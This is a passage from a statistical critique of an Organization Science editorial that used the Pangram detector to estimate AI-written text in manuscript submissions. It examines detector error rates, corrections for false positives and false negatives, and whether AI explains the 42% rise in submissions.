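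Version 3.3.2, the closest to the editors' version, identified only 58% of the AI paragraphs, while Pangram 4 identified 80%. Pangram 4's rate fell to 69% when it received text extracted from a PDF instead of the LaTeX code, and it ranged from 87% for GPT-4.1 to 44% for Claude. Both versions did far worse on proofs. By contrast, the model card for 3.1 lists a false negative rate of 0.00% on 48,443 pieces of AI-generated academic writing.

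These results probably overstate the problem for a management journal, because the paragraphs often contain formulas and Pangram does worse as the amount of mathematics increases. Huang and colleagues also built a competing detector, although Pangram supported their work with $5,000 in research credits. But their finding that Pangram 4 was especially weak on short passages is relevant to anyone who scores abstracts.

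Part of the shortfall arises because Pangram labels a text as AI only when its score is high. Huang and colleagues replaced Pangram's labels with their own cut-off on the score, low enough to catch more AI text but high enough to flag only 0.1% of human passages. Version 3.3.2 then identified 74% of the AI paragraphs, and Pangram 4 identified 91%. Many of the passages that Pangram's labels missed had therefore scored higher than nearly all human text. This supports the editors' decision to use scores instead of labels. With a cut-off at 0.15, they may catch AI-written abstracts that Pangram would have labeled human, though with more false alarms.

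In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors missed at most 0.7% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt, but they were much less reliable when the models received samples of an author's writing to imitate. Authors who paste their own paper into a model unintentionally supply such a sample, which is another reason to expect the detector to miss some AI-written text.

For social science abstracts, the most relevant figure is still version 3.3.2's miss rate of 26.5% on AI-rewritten ones. These tests suggest that the false negative rates the editors quote, 0.45% to 3.8%, are too optimistic for this use. Pangram could plausibly miss a quarter of AI-written abstracts, and the share depends on the language model and on what the author gave it. This does not undermine the editors' claim that AI writing has become common, but it makes comparisons over time less reliable. If newer models are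 harder to detect, the measurements will understate the growth in AI use, and the lowest band will contain more and more AI text.

### Edited text and the middle of the scale

The editors' two middle bands depend on telling AI-edited text apart from both human-written and AI-written text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* tests this distinction. The researchers had three language models edit human texts from five sources, including arXiv abstracts, and scored the results with the two open EditLens models.

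The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well the score separates two groups of texts. The AUC is the probability that a random text from the group with more AI involvement scores higher than a random text from the other group, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Comparison | Larger EditLens model | Smaller EditLens model |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 1.00 | 0.97 |
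| Human and AI-edited | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The larger model is good at detecting that AI had some part in a text, but much worse at distinguishing text that a person wrote and AI edited from text that AI generated. Its AUC of 0.85 on this second task means that if we pick one text of each kind at random, the edited one gets the higher score about 15% of the time. Even with the best cut-off, the model put only 78% of these texts in the correct group.

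Very light editing is also hard to detect. With the cut-off that best separated human from AI-generated text, the larger model flagged 15% of the edited texts in which the AI had changed up to 20% of the words, and 94% of those in which the AI had changed between 60% and 80%. An author who accepts a few suggestions from a chatbot will therefore usually pass as human, but a text that the chatbot has fully rewritten will usually be flagged, much like one it wrote from scratch. Full rewrites may be more common. In 87% of the edited texts (a derived figure), the AI changed between 40% and 80% of the words, although the researchers had set targets of 30%, 50% and 70%.

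The commercial detector probably does better than the open models, but nobody has published a comparable test of version 3.1. For now, the boundary at 0.15 has more support than the one at 0.70, because the method separates human text from AI-edited text better than AI-edited text from AI-generated text.

Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that the prompts in these experiments do not reflect how real authors use AI. They trained a detector with a separate category for human text that AI had polished, and it worked well on polished texts made in the laboratory. On arXiv papers from recent years, it assigned at most 1.1% of passages to that category in any month, compared with up to 31.1% to the AI-generated category. They suggest that people now use AI for much more than polishing, which would support the editors' reading of high scores as heavy AI use. But the detector may also fail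 to recognize how people really polish their papers, perhaps because they go back and forth with a chatbot several times. The arXiv data cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how those papers were written.

### The editorial's own score

The editors know how one text, their own essay, was written. They used AI to help outline and phrase it and to compare it with earlier research, then revised the text extensively by hand. Pangram gave the essay a score of 8.8% and classified it as "100% Human".

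Early in the article, the editors attribute the score to "light AI-based copyediting", but in the discussion they describe the same AI use as "considerable AI use". The second description fits their list of uses better. If it is correct, the lowest band can include papers whose authors relied on AI a good deal and then rewrote its output.

The "100% Human" result is also puzzling because AI wrote the editorial's passage defining the readability measures. If Pangram had detected that passage, it would have reported a small AI share. Assuming the draft it scored included the passage, Pangram must have given the section containing it a score low enough to count as human. This may be a small example of a false negative, in a document the editors could check. One editorial cannot provide an error rate, and the editors do not present it as a test.

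A journal could run a proper test without much difficulty. It could give a chatbot the full text of papers submitted before ChatGPT's release and have it correct, rewrite or replace each abstract. Scoring the results with the same version of Pangram would show which band each kind of AI use falls into and how much of it goes undetected. Jabarian and Imas paid about one cent to score a passage of 199 words. At that price, scoring four AI versions of each of the 2,022 abstracts from the placebo period would cost about $80 (a derived figure), not counting the chatbot's fees. The main obstacle is confidentiality, since the journal would have to share unpublished manuscripts with an AI company or run a model on its own computers. It could avoid this by using papers it has already published, although editors and reviewers helped shape their abstracts.

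## Estimating the share of submissions with AI text

To estimate how common AI text is, the editors score each abstract, sort it into one of the four bands, and plot each band's monthly share of first submissions. They then compare the months before and after ChatGPT's release.

Before the release, the lines are flat and nearly every abstract falls in the lowest band. Afterwards, the lowest band's share immediately starts to drop and the other three rise. Of the 4,715 submissions after the release, Gartenberg and colleagues count 2,754 (58.4%) that scored below 15%, 771 (16.4%) between 15% and 30%, 717 (15.2%) between 30% and 70%, and 473 (10.0%) above 70%. In total, 41.6% of submissions scored above 15%, and 25.2% scored above 30% (all shares of submissions are derived from the counts).

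Those percentages are averages over 39 months in which the share rose steeply, so they overstate AI use in 2023 and understate it in 2026. The editors report that the majority of submissions showed some AI writing by February 2026, but they do not give the monthly numbers behind their chart. Newport writes in *Easy is Overrated*, a blog post that draws on an essay by the journal's AI Task Force, that the share with minimal AI fell from near 100% to "closer to 30%". That would put about 70% of recent abstracts above the 15% line. Newport is describing the same data more precisely, so this figure does not independently confirm the editors' statement.

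How well the data support the word "majority" depends on the exact share. The journal received about 121 scored submissions a month in this period (a derived figure), so chance alone can move a monthly share near one-half by about nine percentage points in either direction. A share of 52% could therefore be above one-half by chance, whereas 70% is well outside that margin.

The mean AI score, which does not depend on the bands, rose from about 0.02 before ChatGPT to 0.21 after it (calculated from the averages in the appendix).

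### Whether an abstract can stand in for a paper

The editors selected the 230 manuscripts for their full-text check by abstract score, not at random. They took many papers with very high scores and added some with medium and low scores for comparison. The last two columns of the table are derived.

| Abstract score | Manuscripts checked | Mean abstract score | Share of the check | Share of all submissions after ChatGPT |
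|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 104 | 0.123 | 45% | 75% |
| 0.30–0.70 | 49 | 0.467 | 21% | 15% |
| Above 0.70 | 77 | 0.955 | 33% | 10% |

The editors divided each manuscript into introduction, theory, methods, results, discussion and conclusion, and scored each section with Pangram. Papers whose abstracts scored above 0.70 had high scores in all six sections. Scores were highest in the sections that are mostly prose, such as the introduction and theory, but the methods and results sections also showed meaningful AI use.

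The method worked less well for the other two groups, whose abstracts had lower scores even though the editors found "high levels of AI usage throughout" these manuscripts too. The editors plotted each abstract's score against the average score of its paper's six sections and found a strong relationship with wide scatter. Some papers with low-scoring abstracts had high scores in the body, and some with high-scoring abstracts had much lower scores there. (The plot has 231 manuscripts, one more than the text reports.) The editors conclude that abstracts are a reasonable proxy in aggregate but that nobody should use one to judge a particular manuscript.

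The first kind of mismatch makes the estimate too low, because a paper with a human-looking abstract and an AI-written theory section counts as having little or no AI. The second kind makes it too high. Errors in the lowest band affect the estimate more because that band is the largest. The share of submissions with AI text somewhere rises by 5.8 percentage points for every 10% of the band's 2,754 papers that have AI text in the body. It falls by 4.2 points for every 10% of the 1,961 papers above the line that have an entirely human body (both figures are derived). The editors do not say how many papers of each kind there were, so the net effect is unknown, but their description of the lowest band suggests an undercount.

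The size of the undercount is hard to estimate, partly because the 104 low-scoring papers seem untypical. Their abstracts averaged 0.123, but the average for all post-ChatGPT abstracts below 0.30 would be only about 0.06 if the sampled averages for the two higher groups hold for all submissions. The check therefore probably over-represents papers near the top of the low group, where AI text in the body is more likely.

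The check also lacks a baseline, because the editors report no scores for full manuscripts from before ChatGPT. A reader therefore cannot tell how high the theory or methods section of a human-written management paper would normally score. If such sections often scored 0.2, some of the apparent AI use in the low group would be detector error. The editors' cost estimate implies a price of roughly 50 cents per PDF, so testing this on a hundred manuscripts from 2021 would cost around $50.

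Other evidence also suggests a real but loose connection between a paper's abstract and the rest of its text. In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the vocabulary of 2,408 preprints resembled that of GPT-3.5. Abstract scores had a correlation of 0.60 with introduction scores and 0.56 with conclusion scores. The researchers take this as support for their view that authors who use AI tend to use it evenly throughout a paper. But a correlation of 0.60 means that abstract scores account for only about a third of the variation in introduction scores, and some of that may come from subject matter. The list of AI-associated words includes "classification" and "synchronization", which a paper on either subject would repeat in every section, with or without AI.

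*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) supplements an analysis of abstracts with 164,579 full texts, because abstracts may not represent whole papers. Many PDFs failed to download, so even this large set is not a random sample. A journal has all its own manuscripts, so it could avoid this problem by scoring a few hundred of them chosen at random.

### How often abstracts from before ChatGPT crossed the lines

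The editors chart the placebo period but do not give an error rate for each band. A reader can work one out from two sets of counts in the article. In tracing where rejected papers ended up, the editors give the number of papers in each band that the journal rejected over the whole period. They also give the number it rejected after ChatGPT's release, at the desk or after review. Subtracting the second number from the first should leave the rejected papers from before the release.

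| | Below 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Above 70% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, whole period | 4,180 | 702 | 639 | 412 | 5,933 |
| Rejected after ChatGPT | 2,328 | 612 | 629 | 412 | 3,981 |
| Difference (derived) | 1,852 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1,952 |

Of 1,952 papers, all assumed to be human-written and from the placebo period, 100 (5.1%) scored above 15%, ten (0.5%) above 30%, and none above 70%.

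The subtraction assumes that both sets of counts cover the same papers and define rejection in the same way, which is doubtful. It implies that the journal rejected 97% of the 2,022 scored submissions that the appendix lists from before ChatGPT. The corresponding figure after ChatGPT is 84%. The gap may exist because the whole-period counts include papers that the journal rejected in a later round, after inviting a revision. Some of those would date from 2023 or later, and the subtraction would wrongly treat them as placebo papers.

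The appendix allows a second estimate that does not involve rejections. Gartenberg and colleagues report that, of all 6,737 scored submissions, 69.3% scored below 15%, 12.9% between 15% and 30%, 10.8% between 30% and 70%, and 7.0% above 70%. Subtracting the 2,022 early papers leaves 4,715, which matches the total in the post-ChatGPT counts, so the two sources almost certainly describe the same papers. Converting the shares to counts and subtracting the post-ChatGPT papers leaves about 1,915 early papers below 15%, 98 between 15% and 30%, 11 between 30% and 70%, and none above 70%. The shares are rounded, so each count could be off by about three, and there could be one early paper above 70%.

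This gives false positive rates of 5.3% at the 15% threshold and 0.5% at the 30% threshold, nearly the same as before. Allowing for chance, the first rate is probably between 4.3% and 6.3%, and the second between 0.3% and 1%. Because the two sets of rates agree, the doubts about the rejection counts are unimportant for this purpose, though the second route is still the better one for anyone who needs the rates.

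A few of these papers may have been flagged correctly. Writing tools built on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, were on sale in 2021 and 2022, and an abstract written with one would count here as a false positive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) face the same issue with web pages from before 2022 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They point out that it makes the false positive rate look too high and the final estimate of AI text too low.

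Their study also shows why a placebo period is useful. They set the cut-off for the open EditLens model to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection, but the model flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. Organization Science's 5% is likewise far above the vendor's published rates, though those may count errors differently. In both cases, the rate measured on the material under study is the one to use.

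### Correcting the share for detector error

Knowing the detector's error rate for human text makes it possible to adjust the observed shares, using the detector's sensitivity and specificity at a given cut-off. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI texts that score above the cut-off, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Specificity is the proportion of human texts that score below it, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

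The abstracts above the line consist of AI texts that the detector caught and human texts that it flagged by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to adjust prevalence estimates for imperfect tests. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied it to preprints, taking their false positive rates from papers written before chatbots, the same approach used here. One of their two methods, which estimates AI use from word frequencies, attributed 13.1% of the early computer science review papers to AI, so they corrected its results. They left Pangram's results uncorrected because it had flagged none of the early papers. Skipping the correction would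 be a mistake at Organization Science's 15% threshold, because Pangram scored one in twenty early abstracts above it.

Taking 5% as the false positive rate, specificity at the 15% line is 0.95. If Pangram caught every AI abstract, sensitivity would be 1, and the true share would be:

(0.416 + 0.95 − 1) / (1 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.366 / 0.95 = 0.385

The table repeats the calculation for the 30% line and for a detector that misses one AI abstract in five. All corrected shares are derived.

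| Cut-off | Observed share | Specificity | Corrected share, sensitivity 1 | Corrected share, sensitivity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41.6% | 0.95 | 38.5% | 48.8% |
| 30% | 25.2% | 0.995 | 24.9% | 31.1% |

Correcting for false positives makes little difference, lowering the first estimate by three percentage points and the second by less than half a point. Missed AI text matters more. Lowering the assumed sensitivity from 1 to 0.8 raises the estimates by about ten and six points. At the 15% line, the two kinds of error cancel out when sensitivity is 0.93. If Pangram's sensitivity is lower than that, as the tests on rewritten abstracts suggest, the editors' uncorrected 41.6% is too low.

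The false positives are also concentrated in the 15–30% band, which the editors describe as collaborative. If 38.5% of the abstracts contain AI text, about 2,900 do not, and at the placebo rate about 140 of those would score in this band. That is nearly a fifth of the 771 abstracts in it. The same calculation gives about 15 false positives among the 717 abstracts in the 30–70% band. In early 2023, when few authors used AI, false positives may have made up much of the 15–30% band.

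After correcting for detector errors, the estimate is still that a majority of February 2026 submissions contained AI text. With a 5% false positive rate and perfect sensitivity, any observed share above 52.5% implies a true share above 50%. An observed share of 70% would imply a true share of 68%, or 87% if sensitivity were 80%.

A share that high also limits how much AI text Pangram can be missing. Even if every abstract that month contained AI text, Pangram would have had to catch 70% of them to produce the observed share. Its sensitivity at the 15% line must therefore have been about 0.7 or higher for the mix of models authors were using that winter, allowing for noise in one month's submissions. The data do not set this limit for earlier months, when the observed share was lower.

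Chance adds little uncertainty to the pooled figures. For the 38.5% estimate, the margin from the limited number of papers is about 1.6 percentage points either way, far smaller than the effect of the unknown sensitivity. The margin is much larger for monthly estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula to count similar comments in peer reviews, describes how to calculate such margins by randomly redrawing the papers and both error rates thousands of times and recomputing the result each time. It also sets negative results to zero. The formula would produce some negative results in the placebo period, in any month when fewer than 5% of abstracts scored above the threshold.

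The formula treats every text as either AI or human, so it has no category for an abstract that a person wrote and a chatbot lightly polished. If a score above 0.30 is meant to indicate substantial AI control, such an abstract should count as a negative. The placebo period has hardly any of these abstracts, so its 0.5% error rate applies only to text that no chatbot touched. Many polished abstracts probably score above 0.30, as the tests of single AI edits suggest. So 25% is a fair estimate of the share of submissions with enough AI involvement to score above 0.30, but the share in which AI did most of the writing could be a good deal smaller.

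### What a placebo period cannot show

The 0.8 sensitivity in the table is an assumption, because the placebo period has almost no AI text on which to measure it, and there is little evidence for any particular value. For the same reason, Visokay and colleagues had to estimate sensitivity from collections of labeled AI text. They also had to leave out collections that overlapped with the detector's training data, which lowered the estimated sensitivity of the open EditLens model on fully AI-generated English text from 0.90 to 0.73. Keeping those collections would have made their estimate of AI text on the web about 20% too low. A journal that used a vendor's own miss rate in the formula would risk the same error.

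Sensitivity can also change from month to month as authors switch to new models. Suppose that half of all abstracts contain AI text all year and the detector's false positive rate stays at 5%, but its sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 when a new model becomes popular. The observed share would drop from 47.5% to 37.5%, falsely suggesting a decline in AI use. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text. They assume a limited range of possible changes in sensitivity and widen their margins of error to match.

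Changes of this size do occur between models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that Pangram 3.3.2 classified as fully human 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released after the journal's data end. The miss rate had no significant relationship with a model's release date, so a journal could not correct for this by assuming that sensitivity declines steadily. It would have to test the detector on each model its authors were likely to use, and still guess how many authors used each one.

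The upward trend at Organization Science is reliable, though its timing and steepness are less certain. The observed share rose from about 5% to well over half. If Pangram became less sensitive over this period, the true rise was larger. If it became more sensitive, the observed rise could exaggerate the growth, but only if Pangram had missed a great deal of AI text in 2023. This is possible, since authors may have used AI more lightly then.

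A placebo period also cannot reveal later changes in how people write. Researchers read a lot of chatbot prose, and some may have picked up its vocabulary and rhythm. An abstract that someone wrote unaided in 2025 might then score higher than one the same person wrote in 2021, and the false positive rate would have risen since the editors were last able to measure it. Changes in who submits or what they write about could have a similar effect.

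Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate shift after their control period, and a typical shift in their model would move the journal's 5% rate to between 3% and 8%. With perfect sensitivity, the corrected share above the 15% line would then be between 36.5% and 39.8% (derived figures). Doubling the false positive rate to 10% would still leave 35%. Changes in human writing could explain the whole result only if authors working without AI crossed the line eight times as often as they did before ChatGPT. These authors would also have to have written 473 abstracts in the top band in a little over three years, although at most one of the 2,022 earlier abstracts scored that high.

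## Whether AI writing explains the 42% rise in submissions

In Organization Science's follow-up essay, the editors call their analyses "unambiguous: the rise in submissions since late 2022 was driven by AI". Their evidence that submissions rose is much stronger than their evidence that AI caused the rise. AI text could have spread through the submissions without increasing their number, if the same authors had sent in as many manuscripts as before and only changed how they wrote them.

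### How the editors calculated 42%

Gartenberg and colleagues compare submissions from January 2022 to November 2023 with those from January 2024 to November 2025, and count 42% more in the later period. Both 23-month periods contain the same calendar months, so seasonal ups and downs cancel out. They start in 2022 to avoid the peak of the pandemic, which had raised submissions by 20%.

They describe the first window as "before ChatGPT", but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so twelve of the 23 months came afterwards. If AI was already adding papers in 2023, those papers raise the baseline and make the increase look smaller. Suppose the journal received 100 submissions a month in 2022 and 110 a month in 2023. The first window would average about 105 a month, and a 42% rise would bring that to 149, which is 49% above the 2022 level. The dates may also be a mistake, since January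 2021 to November 2022 is also 23 months and ends with the release. The published totals are consistent with either set of dates.

The 42% rise could overstate AI's effect for two other reasons. The windows are two years apart, and the editors say submissions were already rising before ChatGPT, but they do not adjust for that trend. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) found that submissions to the preprint server arXiv had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. At that rate, submissions would grow by about 19% in two years without AI (a derived figure). The first window may also start at a low point. Submissions to arXiv dipped after the pandemic surge and began to recover only in mid-2022, and the journal's may have done the same.

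A simpler comparison is between submissions before and after ChatGPT's release. The study covers 6,957 submissions, and the editors' counts by band put 4,715 of them in the 39 months after the release. If the other 2,242 all arrived in the 23 months before it, the monthly average rose about 24%, from about 97 to 121. But the 4,715 probably include only submissions that Pangram scored, and the 220 unscored ones could have arrived in either period. Among scored submissions alone, the average rose 38%, from 88 to 121. If all 220 unscored submissions arrived after the release, the rise was 44%. These averages and percentages are derived from the submission counts. The earlier average includes pandemic submissions from 2021, and the later one includes 2023, when AI writing was still fairly rare, so this comparison probably understates how much volume had risen by 2025.

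The 42% is the growth in the total number of submissions, but some press reports misstate it. Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) gives the figure as the increase in the use of AI in submissions, although it later quotes the editors' abstract correctly. AI use grew far more. The share of abstracts scoring above 15% rose from about 5% before the release to an average of 42% after it, which matches the growth in submissions only by coincidence.

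### Which bands grew

The editors acknowledge that submissions could have risen for other reasons, such as the journal's reputation or authors clearing a backlog. They attribute the rise to AI because submissions in the three higher-scoring bands grew enough to offset the fall in low-scoring submissions and account for the whole increase. The table gives monthly averages of scored submissions, calculated from the counts in each band. The changes do not add up exactly because the earlier counts come from rounded shares.

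| AI score | Per month before ChatGPT | Per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 83.3 | 70.6 | −12.7 |
| 15–30% | 4.3 | 19.8 | +15.5 |
| 30–70% | 0.5 | 18.4 | +17.9 |
| Above 70% | 0 | 12.1 | +12.1 |
| All | 87.9 | 120.9 | +33.0 |

The editors also say that "heavily AI-generated" submissions account for nearly all of the rise. This is true if "heavily" means a score above 30%, because the two bands above that score grew by 30 papers a month, out of a total increase of 33. The band above 70% grew by only 12 papers a month.

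The same pattern would appear even if AI had added no papers. Imagine a journal that receives 100 papers a month, all written without AI. Its reputation improves, and submissions rise to 140. Meanwhile, half of all authors begin to write with AI, but each of them submits the same number of papers as before. The journal now gets 70 papers with AI text and 70 without. Papers without AI have fallen by 30, and papers with AI have risen by 70, which is more than the total increase of 40. An editor might conclude from these numbers that AI caused the growth, even though the journal's improved reputation caused it.

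This would happen at any growing journal where enough authors switch to AI. If monthly volume rises from N₀ to N₁ and a share a of the later papers contains AI text, the number without it falls whenever:

(1 − a) × N₁ < N₀, or a > 1 − N₀/N₁

With 42% growth, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.42, or about 30%. Once more than about 30% of papers contain AI text, the number of papers in the lowest band has to fall, whatever caused the growth. The journal passed that threshold, so the fall fits the editors' explanation and the alternative equally well.

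The pattern rules out the possibility that the growth came from additional papers written without AI. Unless authors who avoid AI stopped submitting, about 13 papers a month that would once have scored low probably now score above 15%. The remaining 33 could exist only because of AI, or they could come from a growing pool of authors who use AI like everyone else.

### Separating extra papers from relabelled ones

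The journal's own records could help. If AI lets people write faster, the same authors should be submitting more often than they used to. Contaldi did this kind of analysis for mathematics papers on arXiv, whose number rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. He used the identity:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

The number of different authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536 and the average number of papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, while the average team shrank from 2.33 authors to 2.09. On a log scale, 67% of the growth came from additional authors, 18% from more papers per author and 15% from smaller teams.

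Organization Science's editors know who their authors are but have not published a similar breakdown, and it would not completely settle the question. A rise in papers per author would point towards AI, but a rise in new authors might come from people who could not have written a paper without AI or from people entering a growing field. Submissions can also rise without anyone writing more papers. If AI makes it quicker to rework a rejected manuscript for another journal, the same paper may be submitted to more journals in a year.

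Contaldi looked instead at when growth in arXiv submissions sped up, using monthly counts rather than an AI detector. Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, about the same as arXiv's long-run rate. From December 2025 to September 2026, they ran 17% above that trend. He links the jump to AI agents that can carry out long research tasks, and finds that earlier chatbots had no measurable effect on volume outside computer science. He had such an agent do the analysis and write the first draft. Nearly all of the journal's data come from before the jump, so the arXiv counts give little support to the view that chatbots had already caused a large rise in output.

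By contrast, arXiv submissions in economics and quantitative finance, which are closer to management, grew by 15.9% a year over the same period, and growth picked up around the end of 2024. That rate compounds to about 34% over two years, not far from the journal's 42%. But it is unclear from these counts whether economists were writing more papers or posting more of them on arXiv. The journal could fit the same kind of trend to its own monthly submissions, which it has charted since 2013, to see when they rose above the trend.

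### Whether authors write more once they use AI

The editors also cite *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The study counted authors as AI adopters from the first month in which one of their abstracts showed signs of AI writing, and compared them with similar authors who had no such abstracts. Adopters posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The 36% that the editors give for all three servers applies only to arXiv, and SSRN is the better comparison for a management journal.

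Even if AI caused all of this extra output, it would explain only part of a 42% rise. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month, and half come from adopters who write 36.2% more than they would without AI. Without AI, those adopters would have sent about 37 papers instead of 50, and the journal would have received 87, so AI raised submissions by 15%. With the SSRN figure, the rise is 23%. To explain the full 42%, adopters would have to write about two and a half times as many papers as they would without AI (derived figures). The effect may have grown since 2024 as models improved, and AI may also have brought in authors who would not otherwise have submitted.

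The preprint estimates may themselves be too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that the way of dating adoption can create an apparent effect. The month before an author's first flagged abstract has, by definition, no flagged abstracts. Someone who posts five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to flag one, so months without flags tend to be months with few papers. The study measures later output against that quiet month, so output appears to rise even if AI changed nothing. In a simple model where the detector flags each paper with probability p, the false effect is:

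−log(1 − p)

If the detector flags 14.7% of papers, this comes to an apparent increase of about 17% (a derived figure).

Renault and colleagues then reran the analysis on arXiv data with flags unrelated to AI. When they flagged abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find", the average effect was 0.37 on a log scale, compared with 0.36 for their version of the AI detector. Random flags gave 0.30. The AI detector gave 0.11 when applied to a period before ChatGPT.

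In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of their result. They compared their detector with random flags assigned at the same rate, and the detector showed an effect about 13% larger. In another test, they identified adopters from their 2023 abstracts and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which avoids the quiet month. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strictly they defined AI writing, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. This comparison has no control group, so it includes any general growth in preprints. A version with a deliberately conservative control group found an increase of about 7%.

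So a positive association remains, but it is probably well below 36% on arXiv. If adopters write 17% more, AI raises volume in the example above by only 8%. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase, because authors choose whether and when to adopt it. People who already write a lot may be the most eager to use it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives some evidence of this. Among the 1.1 million papers it covers, those whose first authors post preprints frequently show more signs of AI writing.

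Some estimates for the social sciences, based on published articles, are larger. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025, revised October 2026), Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch followed 107,418 researchers. They chose twelve words that had become much more common since ChatGPT's release, and classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if those words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after 2022 than before. They matched each AI-assisted writer to a researcher with a similar earlier record whose use of the words had not risen. The AI-assisted writers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

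These articles all passed peer review, so the result is not limited to preprints. But the classification probably has a weakness like the one in the preprint study. A researcher who never used the twelve words before 2023 counts as AI-assisted as soon as one of them appears, and researchers who publish more papers have more chances to use one. Matching researchers on earlier output does not solve this, because later output affects the classification. The true effect is therefore likely to be smaller than 72%, though nobody has measured by how much.

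### The test of publication incentives

The editors tested a possible cause by comparing schools. The University of Texas at Dallas keeps a database of articles published since 1990 in the 24 journals on its list. It uses the database to rank the top 100 business schools, according to its *Research Rankings Overview*, and published the first ranking in 2005. If some schools began to reward publications in these journals more strongly after that, their researchers would have more reason to use AI to produce papers.

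The editors compare two groups of 48 schools that had similar records before 2005. In the first group, the "responders," each school's yearly output in the 24 journals rose by more than the median between 1990–2004 and 2005–2020. The classification uses no data from after 2020, so changes since ChatGPT's release could not affect it.

A rise in a school's output is a rough measure of incentives, because it can have many causes, such as hiring more researchers. Output rose across the field. UT Dallas' *UTD Top 100 Business School Research Rankings™ Show Increase in Research Productivity* reports that the top 100 schools' total rose from 5,766 articles in 2000–2004 to more than 12,600 in a later five-year period.

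The editors estimate this regression:

Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + β(Responderₛ × Postₜ) + εₛₜ

Y is the number of papers that school s submits to Organization Science in month t. The school fixed effect α allows for some schools always submitting more than others. The month fixed effect γ captures anything that affects all schools at once, including any shared effect of ChatGPT. Responder is 1 for responder schools, Post is 1 from November 2022 onwards, and ε is the remaining variation. So β is the increase in monthly submissions per school at responder schools minus the increase at the others. If responders went from 0.3 to 0.5 papers a month and the others from 0.2 to 0.3, β would be 0.1.

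The editors run the regression for all submissions and for each band. The standard errors, in brackets, show the uncertainty in each estimate. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| AI score | Extra monthly submissions, all schools | Without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 0.101 (0.040) | 0.067 (0.036) |
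| Below 15% | −0.005 (0.029) | −0.009 (0.027) |
| 15–30% | 0.060 (0.016) | 0.048 (0.015) |
| 30–70% | 0.032 (0.010) | 0.024 (0.009) |
| Above 70% | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.007 (0.006) |

Of the extra 0.101 submissions a month, 0.060 fall in the 15–30% band, which the editors consider collaborative. The estimate for submissions above 70% is 0.014 and is significant only at the 10% level. When schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded, this estimate halves and is no longer significant.

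The responders' additional papers lean towards lighter AI use than the journal's growth as a whole. The 15–30% band accounts for 57% of the responders' extra papers above the 15% line, but only 34% of the journal's overall growth above that line (derived figures). This does not fit the editors' conclusion that incentives explain "heavy reliance on AI writing in manuscripts" in particular. The French business school EDHEC goes further than the editors in its summary, which says that schools with strong incentives had the sharpest rise in "AI-heavy" submissions.

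A few schools also have a large influence on the result. The overall estimate fell by a third when the editors left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, which, judging by the numbers of observations, were only four of the 96. Those schools may face unusually strong incentives, which would support the editors' argument. But they may also have growing faculties, or authors who use AI mainly to improve their English.

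A more basic problem is that the regression measures growth in the number of papers, not percentage growth. The editors matched schools on their output before 2005 and then chose responders because their output grew more afterwards, so by 2021 the responders were probably submitting more papers to begin with. If a responder submits 0.4 papers a month, its match submits 0.2, and both grow by 38%, the responder adds 0.15 papers and its match adds 0.08. The regression would show a difference of about 0.08 even though both schools reacted to ChatGPT in the same way. School fixed effects do not remove this difference, because they adjust for each school's usual level but not for larger schools adding more papers at the same growth rate. A regression on percentage growth, like those in the preprint studies, would be a better test. The editors could run it on the data they already have, and also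 check whether the two groups were already growing at different rates in 2021 and 2022.

Even if the estimate is correct, it accounts for little of the total rise. An extra 0.101 papers a month from each of 48 responders adds up to about five papers a month, or roughly 15% of the monthly increase of 33 papers (derived figures). The full contribution could be larger, because schools outside the matched sample may face similar incentives.

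## Measuring the change in writing quality

The editors' other main finding is that submissions have become harder to read. They measured this with a program that counts syllables, sentences and certain words in the abstract of every first submission since 2013. They did not use Pangram for this measurement.

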